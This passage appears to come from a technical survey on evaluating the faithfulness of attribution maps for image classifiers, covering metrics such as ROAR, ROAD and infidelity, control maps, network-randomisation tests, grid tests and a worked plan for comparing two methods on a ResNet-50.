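A fill should remove information without making the image look strange to the network. Picard and colleagues measured removal by how far the logits fell, and strangeness by the distance from the image's internal features to those of the nearest familiar image. The fills that removed the most information also produced the strangest images, and software that paints in plausible content had the same trade-off. When the image contained only the fill, the network still predicted some class confidently for most fills, so these fills don't represent an absence of evidence. Picard and colleagues propose generating a fill for which the network's last hidden layer is zero, which gives a better compromise but ties the fill to one network.

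ROAR (Remove and Retrain) avoids testing a network on unfamiliar images by training a new one on the altered images. It computes maps for the whole training set, replaces the pixels ranked most relevant in every image, and trains the new network on the results. If accuracy falls sharply, the replaced pixels must have been important, since the new network was trained on images with the same kind of gaps. Tomsett and colleagues left ROAR out of their study because it takes a lot of computation and can only score a method as a whole, not individual maps.

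Gevaert and colleagues make the more basic objection that ROAR doesn't test the original network. Suppose again that two pixels always have the same value and that the network's logit is $2x_1$. The correct gradient map is (2, 0). If we remove the first pixel from every image, the new network learns to use the second and loses no accuracy. The same happens if we follow the wrong map (0, 2), so ROAR gives both maps the same score. The shape of the removed region may also reveal the class. If a map marks all the white pixels of a handwritten 7 and we paint them grey, the new network can still recognize the digit from its grey shape.

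ROAR is a reasonable test for users who want to know about the data. The researcher studying tumours, for example, would find it useful to learn that neither pixel is indispensable. But ROAR doesn't help an engineer who is auditing one network.

ROAD (Remove and Debias), one of the metrics in LATEC, avoids retraining. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so the gaps are less conspicuous and their shape reveals less. This may remove almost nothing when a map selects scattered pixels in a smooth area, because their neighbours restore them almost exactly. A fine-grained map may therefore score worse than one that selects large blobs. Arguably, this is not a flaw, because a pixel that its neighbours determine carries no information of its own and no test should count it as lost.

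The reply is right about what information the image contains, but it doesn't show which information the network uses. In the example of the two equal pixels, filling in the first from the second restores its value, so the output of $2x_1$ barely changes. ROAD therefore can't detect that the network uses the first pixel, and neither could ROAR. Setting the first pixel to black does reveal this, but only by creating an image in which the two pixels differ, which never occurs in the data. Testing what a network computes may therefore require unrealistic images, because a test limited to realistic images measures only how the network behaves on them.

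### Faulty metrics or different quantities?

Disagreement between metrics need not be a defect if they are meant to measure different quantities, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They compare infidelity with two metrics developed for text. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score when we remove the most important features, and a large drop is good. Sufficiency is the drop when we keep only those features, and a small drop is good.

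Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features, each present or absent, to prove that the three metrics can reverse one another's rankings. The model's score is 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. With only two features left, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, and 6 for features 3 and 4. The table compares three maps. Infidelity removes one feature at a time, and the other two metrics use the two features with the highest values in each map.

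| Map | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each metric ranks a different map first, and any two metrics rank at least two of the maps in opposite order. The calculations are exact, so sampling error does not explain these differences. Odd model behavior does not explain them either, because adding a feature never lowers the model's score.

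The metrics conflict partly because they perturb the input differently. If infidelity instead removes two neighbouring features at a time, counting the fourth as a neighbour of the first, the three maps score 85.2, 27.7 and 8.1 after optimal scaling. This puts them in the same order as comprehensiveness does. Two metrics with different formulas can therefore agree if they make similar changes to the input.

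Shanklin and colleagues describe eight metrics using the same three parts: the changed inputs, the rule for judging the model's response to each, and the way of combining the results. For infidelity, these are the perturbation distribution, the squared error and the average. They conclude that all eight share the idea that a faithful explanation makes a correct claim about the model's behaviour, but this idea doesn't determine what the claim is. One can read a map as a prediction of how the output will change, a ranking of the pixels, or a selection of the pixels that matter, and it may be accurate in one sense but not another.

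On this account, the purpose of the explanation must justify the choice of metric. Their example is the notice that a US lender must send to a rejected applicant, stating the main reasons. Suppose that a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, though neither raises it alone, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons would list the missed payments and the enquiries. But correcting either of the other two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the notice is meant to help applicants find errors, this counts against using Shapley values to choose the reasons. Single removals aren't always the right standard either, because if two factors were present and either was enough to trigger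 a penalty, removing just one would change nothing.

The less charitable view is that the metrics are faulty, and Tomsett and colleagues' results support it to some extent. A metric whose ranking depends on the colour of the fill, or that prefers an edge detector to real attribution methods, has a problem that no account of different purposes explains away. The two views lead to different predictions:

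| Test | If the metrics are faulty | If they measure different quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Use many more samples and images | noise shrinks, and with it the disagreement | the disagreement remains |
| Score maps of a model without interactions, whose contributions are known | some metric prefers a wrong map to the exact one | the exact map comes first, or ties for first, on every metric |
| Measure the same quantity in two ways | the rankings differ | the rankings agree |
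| Fix one use and check which maps serve it best | no metric predicts this well | the metric that matches the use does |

The first test detects only noise, because taking more samples doesn't remove a systematic bias. Noise is clearly a large part of the problem for the faithfulness correlation with 20 random sets, but it can't explain the reversal that Tomsett and colleagues found with 10,000 images. The test with known contributions must compare other maps with the exact one, because two inexact maps can legitimately swap ranks even in a linear model, as (3.4, 3.6) and (10, 1) do.

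How to interpret the fill's effect depends on what the fill represents. If black, white and random colours are all meant to represent missing information, they are three ways of measuring one quantity, and the low correlations that Stassin and colleagues found reflect measurement error. If a user wants to know what happens when part of a photograph turns black, black and white fills define different quantities and needn't agree. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of reference can be either a source of measurement error or part of the definition of what is measured.

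The most direct test fixes a use for the attribution maps, but it requires a measure of success independent of the metrics. Yeh and colleagues ran a small test of this kind with 16 people, and the map with the lower infidelity was hardly more useful to the participants.

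## How can a test show that a map says more about the model than a trivial map does?

A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without a comparison. If a map leaves 60% of the blank map's score $D$ unexplained, that could be a good result, or a blurred spot in the middle of the photograph might do just as well. Control maps, which contain no information about the network, help to tell these cases apart. A method's score is evidence about the network only if it is better than the control maps' scores on the same images and perturbations.

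### Five control maps

| Control map | How it can get a good score | What a method rules out by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | It can't, because it predicts no change | The map is no better than having no map |
| Constant | Removing more pixels usually lowers the output more | The score reflects only how much the test removed |
| Random | Removing enough of any image changes the prediction | The score reflects only the damage to the image |
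| Centred blob | Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle | The map reflects only where objects usually are |
| Edge detector | Objects often have more edges than sky or walls | The map only traces the picture |

The constant map can be a strong control. Yeh and colleagues' ImageNet squares had sides of 10 to 30 pixels, so a constant map of contributions predicts a drop nine times as large for the largest squares as for the smallest. If larger squares usually cause larger drops, that prediction is partly right. Metrics that use only the order of the pixels can't score a zero or constant map, which has no order, so they need a random map as the control instead. Averaging over several random maps is best, because a single one may score well by chance.

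### When the controls win

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, trained networks to tell AI-generated photographs in marketplace reviews from real ones, and asked whether an attribution map could serve as evidence for the verdict. On 184 images, infidelity was 3.31 for Integrated Gradients, 2.14 for Grad-CAM and 1.22 for Grad-CAM++, a variant with different channel weights. The control maps, which don't depend on the detector, scored about 1.1 to 1.2. All three methods therefore predicted the detector's response worse than the controls did, though Grad-CAM++ was only slightly worse.

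Differences in map scale don't explain this result, because Kuturin and colleagues' protocol scales each map optimally. After this scaling, no map can score worse than the zero map. They didn't include a zero map, but its score $D$ must be at least 3.31 if every map was tested on the same images and perturbations. In that case, the controls left at most 1.2/3.31, or 36%, of $D$ unexplained, so they predicted most of the squared change in the output.

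They probably did so by predicting the average drop. Each perturbation replaced 20% of the cells in a 24 by 24 grid, or about 115 cells. If the map's values are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the test picks the cells at random, the sum of the values in those cells varies by only about 5% from one perturbation to the next, so the random control works almost like a constant map. If the perturbations usually move the output in the same direction by a similar amount, a constant prediction is hard to improve on.

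A linear model with four regions shows how large this effect can be. The regions contribute 3, 2, 2 and 1 to the output, and the test removes each pair equally often.

| Map | Infidelity after optimal scaling | Infidelity after also subtracting the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (3, 2, 2, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Differences only (1, 0, 0, −1) | 16.0 | 0 |
| Constant (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Zero | 16.7 | 0.67 |

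The map (1, 0, 0, −1) correctly describes how the regions differ but contains no information about the average drop, and its infidelity is almost as high as the zero map's. Subtracting the average drop and the average prediction before computing the error makes this map's error lower than the constant map's instead of higher. Integrated Gradients maps have both positive and negative values, which may be why they did so badly on the detector.

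A deletion test supports this explanation. Kuturin and colleagues blurred regions from most to least important, measured the average drop in the detector's output, and subtracted the drop for a random map on the same image. They used 200 real photographs that an AI tool had edited in one place and 60 fully generated images. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Map | Infidelity | Advantage over random, edited | Advantage over random, generated |
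|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 3.31 | 0.119 [0.088, 0.158] | 0.069 [0.048, 0.092] |
| Grad-CAM | 2.14 | 0.006 [−0.034, 0.053] | −0.042 [−0.077, −0.011] |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1.22 | −0.002 [−0.027, 0.036] | −0.016 [−0.038, 0.007] |
| Centred blob | about 1.1 to 1.2 | 0.037 [−0.055, 0.098] | −0.058 [−0.120, −0.002] |
| Edge detector | about 1.1 to 1.2 | 0.015 [−0.009, 0.040] | −0.037 [−0.085, 0.005] |

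Integrated Gradients has the worst infidelity but is the only map in the table that clearly beats a random one in the deletion test. It finds regions that affect the model's output, even though its values don't predict the size of the effect. The comparison is imperfect because Kuturin and colleagues don't specify which of their detectors produced the infidelity scores, and they used only eight perturbations per score.

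The test's result depends heavily on the detector. An earlier version classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and on those photographs no method clearly beat the random map. On the later detector, 12 of 17 maps did. A deletion test has little to measure when a network hardly responds to an image, so a map that only ties with the random map isn't necessarily uninformative.

In the same study, the controls had better stability scores than the three methods simply because they depend little, if at all, on the image. The score was one minus the rank correlation between the maps of an image and a slightly noisy copy, taking the worse of two copies, so lower is better. The controls scored 0. The three methods scored 0.91 to 1.09, which means the noise left almost no correlation in the order of the cells.

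### Randomising the network

Another way to test a method is to change the network and check whether the map changes too. In their parameter test, Adebayo and colleagues replace the trained weights with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back to the layer nearest the input. In a second version, they randomise one layer at a time and keep the trained weights in the others. In their label test, they shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network can't have learned what a given class looks like, so its map should differ from that of a network trained on the correct labels.

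The gradient and Grad-CAM passed these tests. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, since their maps hardly changed no matter how many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison used absolute or signed values. With absolute values, the maps of the trained and randomised networks remained similar, and a bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had been randomised. With signed values, the rank correlation between the maps fell to about zero almost immediately.

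Black pixels alone can produce this pattern. Suppose that 80% of an image is black, encoded as 0. The gradient times input maps of two unrelated networks are then both zero on the black pixels. If the other values are independent, the rank correlation of the absolute maps is 0.98, because the black pixels rank last in both. With random signs, the correlation of the signed maps is 0. A black pixel contributes nothing relative to a black baseline in any network, so the high correlation isn't an error of the method. But a person who looks at the outline of the digit learns little about the network.

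Yeh and colleagues ran a milder version of the test on a ResNet-50, randomising only its last layer:

| Map | Rank correlation, signed | Rank correlation, absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Square (lowest infidelity for removed squares) | 0.13 | 0.28 |

The Square map changes most in absolute value when the network changes, which Yeh and colleagues take as support for the view that low infidelity goes with faithfulness. The change may also have another cause. The Square map has high max-sensitivity on ImageNet, and a map that changes greatly under slight noise will probably also change when the network does.

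This is a general weakness of the randomisation test. A method that draws fresh random numbers for every map would pass it perfectly. In the 2022 paper that introduced division by the root mean square, Binder and colleagues showed that uninformative maps can easily do well on the test. They also objected that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If one channel has an activation of 100 and another has 1, the first will probably still dominate the output after the layers above it receive random weights. Even a faithful map may therefore change only partially, so the amount of change is a poor basis for ranking methods.

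### Why Guided Backpropagation can fail one test and win another

Guided Backpropagation failed the randomisation test, yet in Yeh and colleagues' ImageNet results it had an infidelity of 0.15, against 0.25 for the gradient. The two results are compatible. Suppose that a method gives the same map $\Phi$ for a trained network $f$ and a randomised network $g$. If $\Delta_f$ and $\Delta_g$ are the drops in their outputs, the triangle inequality gives

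$$\sqrt{\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi, f)} + \sqrt{\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi, g)} \;\geq\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta_f - \Delta_g)^2\big]}$$

for raw maps. The map can't predict both networks well if they respond differently, but it may predict the trained one well and the randomised one badly. Infidelity on the trained network only measures the first of these errors.

A method can thus predict a network's behaviour without using what the network has learned, for example by tracing objects that most networks would respond to. Attention rollout is a clear case in Kuturin and colleagues' results. It multiplies the attention matrices of a vision transformer, which record how much each patch draws on the others. Their detector consists of a fixed, pretrained transformer with a small trained classifier on top. Attention rollout never uses that classifier, so replacing it with a random one would leave the map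 unchanged. Yet attention rollout had the third-largest advantage over a random map on both sets of photographs.

Whether this counts against the map depends on what someone wants to learn from it. Attention rollout may be enough for someone who only wants to know which regions to cover. But it can't show what the trained classifier does with those regions, and it would be useless for finding a fault in the classifier.

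Another useful control is to compute the same method's map on a randomised network and score it on the trained network. If Guided Backpropagation's map of a randomised ResNet also scored about 0.15, the method's lead over the gradient would come from the photograph and the architecture. If that map scored much worse, the trained weights would have contributed to the original map's score. This comparison doesn't require deciding how similar two maps may look, and a noisy map can't do well on it just by changing when the weights are randomised.

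### Tests with a known answer

Yeh and colleagues' test with 16 people had a known answer, because each classifier used only one half of the image, either the animal (a bird or frog) or the caption beside it. They trained the first classifier on matching pictures and captions, and the second on data in which the picture often showed the wrong animal. The first was 90% accurate with only the animal visible and 50% with only the caption. The second was 98% accurate with only the caption visible and 50% with only the animal. The table adds results for Integrated Gradients and a map optimised for this test to those for the gradient and SmoothGrad.

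| Map | Infidelity | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | about 15 of 32 | 0.47 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | about 16 of 32 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | about 17 of 32 | 0.53 |
| Optimised for this test | 0.00 | about 28 of 32 | 0.88 |

Yeh and colleagues conclude that infidelity generally agrees with how well people do. The optimised map clearly helped, since someone guessing would get 28 or more answers right only about once in 100,000 attempts. But Yeh and colleagues fitted this map to perturbations that removed either the left or the right half of the picture, the same halves people had to choose between, so it contained the answer in exactly the form the question required. When the other three maps are ranked by accuracy, each differs from the next by a single answer. The study shows that people can read a map fitted to their question, but it is little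 evidence that lower infidelity makes maps more useful in general. A fairer comparison would add up each of the other maps over the two halves and show people the two totals.

Grid tests provide a known answer without fitting anything. Rao and colleagues used them in 2022 to compare attribution methods. One places photographs of, say, nine different classes in a 3 by 3 grid and computes the map for one of the classes. The score is the share of the positive attribution that falls in the cell with that class:

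$$L_c = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{cell } c} \max(A_i, 0)}{\sum_{i} \max(A_i, 0)}$$

This score has a built-in control. If a method gives the same map for every class, its nine shares add up to 1, so their average is exactly 1/9. This holds for a centred blob, the output of an edge detector and any other map that does not depend on the class.

However, the network may use other cells, for example if a photograph of a lake raises the score for "duck". Rao and colleagues therefore also tested networks in which the class score receives no information from outside its own cell, so any attribution elsewhere must be wrong. The gradient always passes this test because it is exactly zero for disconnected pixels. Grad-CAM can fail because it computes one weight per channel and applies it to the whole grid, including disconnected cells. A perfect score shows only that the attribution is in the right cell,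 and the map could still rank the pixels within that cell in the wrong order.

Synthetic images allow finer tests. FunnyBirds is a dataset of computer-rendered birds with parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. Researchers can render the same bird without its beak, instead of covering the beak with a grey square, and compare the beak's attribution with the resulting drop in the network's output. This avoids having to choose what fills the removed area, but removing one part at a time still favours occlusion over methods that divide joint effects among parts. A good result on rendered birds may also not carry over to a network trained on photographs.

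It is important that the known answer concerns the network. Kuturin and colleagues' edited photographs come with masks that mark where the editing tool was supposed to make changes. For one image generator, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the mask, and nothing guarantees that the detector uses the edited region anyway. They measured how well each map's ranking separated pixels inside the mask from those outside:

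| Map | Match with the mask | Advantage over random in the deletion test |
|---|---|---|
| Combination of three region-based maps | 0.466 | 0.155 |
| Centred blob | 0.462 | 0.037 (interval includes 0) |
| Occlusion | 0.256 | 0.176 |
| Random | 0.170 | – |

The blob matches the masks almost as well as the best method because large edits tend to cover the centre. On the eight photographs with the largest edits, the blob scored 0.925 and the combined map 0.743. On small edits the combined map did better, scoring 0.336 to the blob's 0.290. Occlusion matches the masks much less well than the blob does, but it is far better at finding regions that affect the detector. Without the blob as a control, a reader might have taken 0.466 as evidence that the combined map had located the edits.

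### Do faithful maps help people?

The bird-and-frog study is small, but Fel, looking back in 2025 on larger experiments, also concluded that faithfulness scores poorly predict how much maps help people. In one kind of experiment, participants study photographs with the network's predictions and maps, then try to guess what the network will predict for new photographs. A second group does the same without maps. If both groups guess equally well, the maps haven't helped people learn how the network behaves.

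An accurate map may highlight an animal's head for both "husky" and "wolf" without revealing which features of the head separate the two classes. Also, infidelity adds up thousands of pixel values, whereas people notice bright areas, so a plotting choice that changes the brightness can affect them more than an improvement in infidelity.

Tests with people can't replace faithfulness tests, because a convincing map may make people confident in a wrong account of the network. In a useful test with people, the experimenter asks them a question about the network with a known answer and checks whether they get it right, rather than asking whether they like or trust the map.

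### Methods that optimise the metric

Some recent methods produce maps by directly optimising insertion and deletion. *Learn to Rank* trains a second network, the explainer, to output a map in a single step. Both metrics sort the pixels, and a small change in a pixel's value usually leaves the order unchanged, so training receives no signal. The method therefore replaces the strict order with a table of weights between 0 and 1 that specify how strongly each pixel occupies each rank. Each step of the test then removes a weighted mixture of regions, and the metric changes smoothly with the map. The method also varies the grid of regions during training to keep the explainer from exploiting pixel-level artefacts, which suggests that such shortcuts are a real risk.

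Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, search for a good order separately for each image. Let $G(X)$ be the network's response when only the regions in $X$ are visible, and $U$ the set of all regions. Their search maximises

$$F(X) = G(X) + G(U) - G(U \setminus X)$$

which is large if the chosen regions are enough for the prediction and if removing them destroys it. The usual greedy search adds the best remaining region at each step, which takes 1,275 comparisons for 50 regions. PhaseWin discards weak candidates early and compares only promising ones, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of regions instead of its square. Gu and colleagues report that it nearly matches greedy search on insertion and deletion and beats all the other methods they tested.

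These scores confirm that the search works, but they can't also validate the map, for the same reason that the Square map's low infidelity couldn't. Suppose 50 regions are equally important, but the response to each partly hidden image varies with a standard deviation of 0.05 for reasons unrelated to its content. The best of the 50 regions will then appear about 0.11 better than average. A search that picks it gets a higher insertion score, even though that region is no more important than the others. A more thorough search exploits more of this chance variation.

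Testing a trained explainer on new photographs shows whether it has memorised its training images, but doesn't rule out that it has learned how the network reacts to blurred or blacked-out regions in general. It is better to test with a fill and shapes that weren't used in the optimisation, or to use a different kind of test, such as a grid with disconnected cells.

Optimising a metric is legitimate if the metric measures exactly what the user wants to know. For example, PhaseWin's ordering of regions can correctly identify a few that are enough to restore a prediction on a given background. The score applies only to those partly hidden images, so a claim about what the network uses in the original photograph needs separate evidence.

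### Comparing two methods on one network

Suppose an engineer has to choose between Integrated Gradients and occlusion to find which parts of a photograph would change a ResNet-50's prediction if covered. Both methods give contributions, so the engineer could compare them directly, as follows.

| Decision | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Log-odds of the predicted class | They don't saturate like probabilities, and adding the same function to every logit doesn't change them |
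| Photographs | 400 that played no part in training or in choosing settings | Settings such as patch size can change a score more than the choice of method does |
| Perturbation | Two separate 32-pixel squares at random positions, filled with the mean colour | Covering two areas at once penalises double counting, and equal sizes keep a constant map from gaining by predicting the effect of area |
| Other sizes and fills | Repeat with 64-pixel squares and with blur | The order of the methods may hold for only one size or fill |
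| Map units | Mean-colour baseline for both methods, with each occlusion value divided by the number of pixels in its patch | Both maps then describe the same change and add up correctly over a square |
| Normalisation | Raw infidelity, infidelity after scaling with $\beta \geq 0$, and $\beta$ itself, with both scores divided by $D$ | This separates errors of size from errors of pattern, keeps the sign, and gives every photograph the same weight |
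| Average drop | Also report the correlation after subtracting the averages | A map may score well only by predicting the average |
| Controls | Zero, constant, 20 random maps, centred blob, edge detector, and each method's map of a randomised network | Each rules out a different trivial reason for a good score |
| Samples | 200 perturbations to estimate $\beta$ and another 1,000 to score, the same for every map | Separate samples avoid the downward bias in scaled scores, and shared ones cancel much of the noise |
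| Numerical error | Integrated Gradients with 100 and with 200 steps | If the two maps differ noticeably, the score partly reflects the approximation |
| Seeds | Three sets of perturbations, and several training runs only if the claim is about ResNet-50s in general | An audit concerns one network, but a claim about an architecture needs more than one |
| Comparison | Difference between the methods on each photograph, with a 95% interval | Some photographs are hard for every method, and pairing removes this variation |
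| Second metric | Deletion by 16-pixel patches | It tests the order of the regions, while infidelity tests their values |

Comparing the methods photograph by photograph can matter as much as the number of photographs. Suppose the methods leave 80% and 76% of $D$ unexplained on average, each score has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between photographs, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.9. With 50 photographs, the difference of 4 points has a margin of error of about 8 points if the scores are treated as independent. Using the difference on each photograph reduces the margin to 2.5 points, which is small enough to separate the methods.

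The interval should treat near-duplicate photographs as one observation. Kuturin and colleagues found that their 368 edited photographs showed only 217 different scenes. Resampling scenes instead of photographs widened the intervals by 5 to 64%.

Repeating the test with another fill is worth the extra computation. On Kuturin and colleagues' earlier detector, the region-based maps did worse than a random map when the fill was blur and better when it was the average colour, although neither difference was statistically clear. Blur also favours occlusion if occlusion uses blur, so the main test here uses a fill that both methods share.

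The engineer should decide how to count failures before computing any scores. In Kuturin and colleagues' study, RISE appeared to place its highest value inside the edited region 80% of the time, but only 5 of its 200 maps had any positive values to test. Another method produced a map of zeros for every photograph because of how the software computed attention. They also found that their code had stretched maps of the central crop over the whole photograph. Before they corrected this, the centred blob had seemed clearly better than the combined map. The correction raised the combined map's match with the masks from 0.398 to 0.489 and barely changed the blob's.

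The results should include each map's score and the choices behind the map. Sarpong and Commey name five choices that can define an attribution: the representation of missing features, the reference image, the path from that image to the input, the perturbation distribution, and the rule for passing contributions through the network. In this comparison, the reference image and perturbations matter for both methods, but the path matters only for Integrated Gradients.

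Suppose finally that occlusion leaves 76% of $D$ unexplained, Integrated Gradients 80% and the centred blob 75%. Occlusion beats Integrated Gradients, but the engineer has no reason to use either map to predict the effect of covering part of a photograph, because a blob that ignores the network does at least as well. If occlusion beats the blob in the deletion test, its ranking of regions may still help to find the influential ones, but its values are still poor estimates of how much those regions matter.
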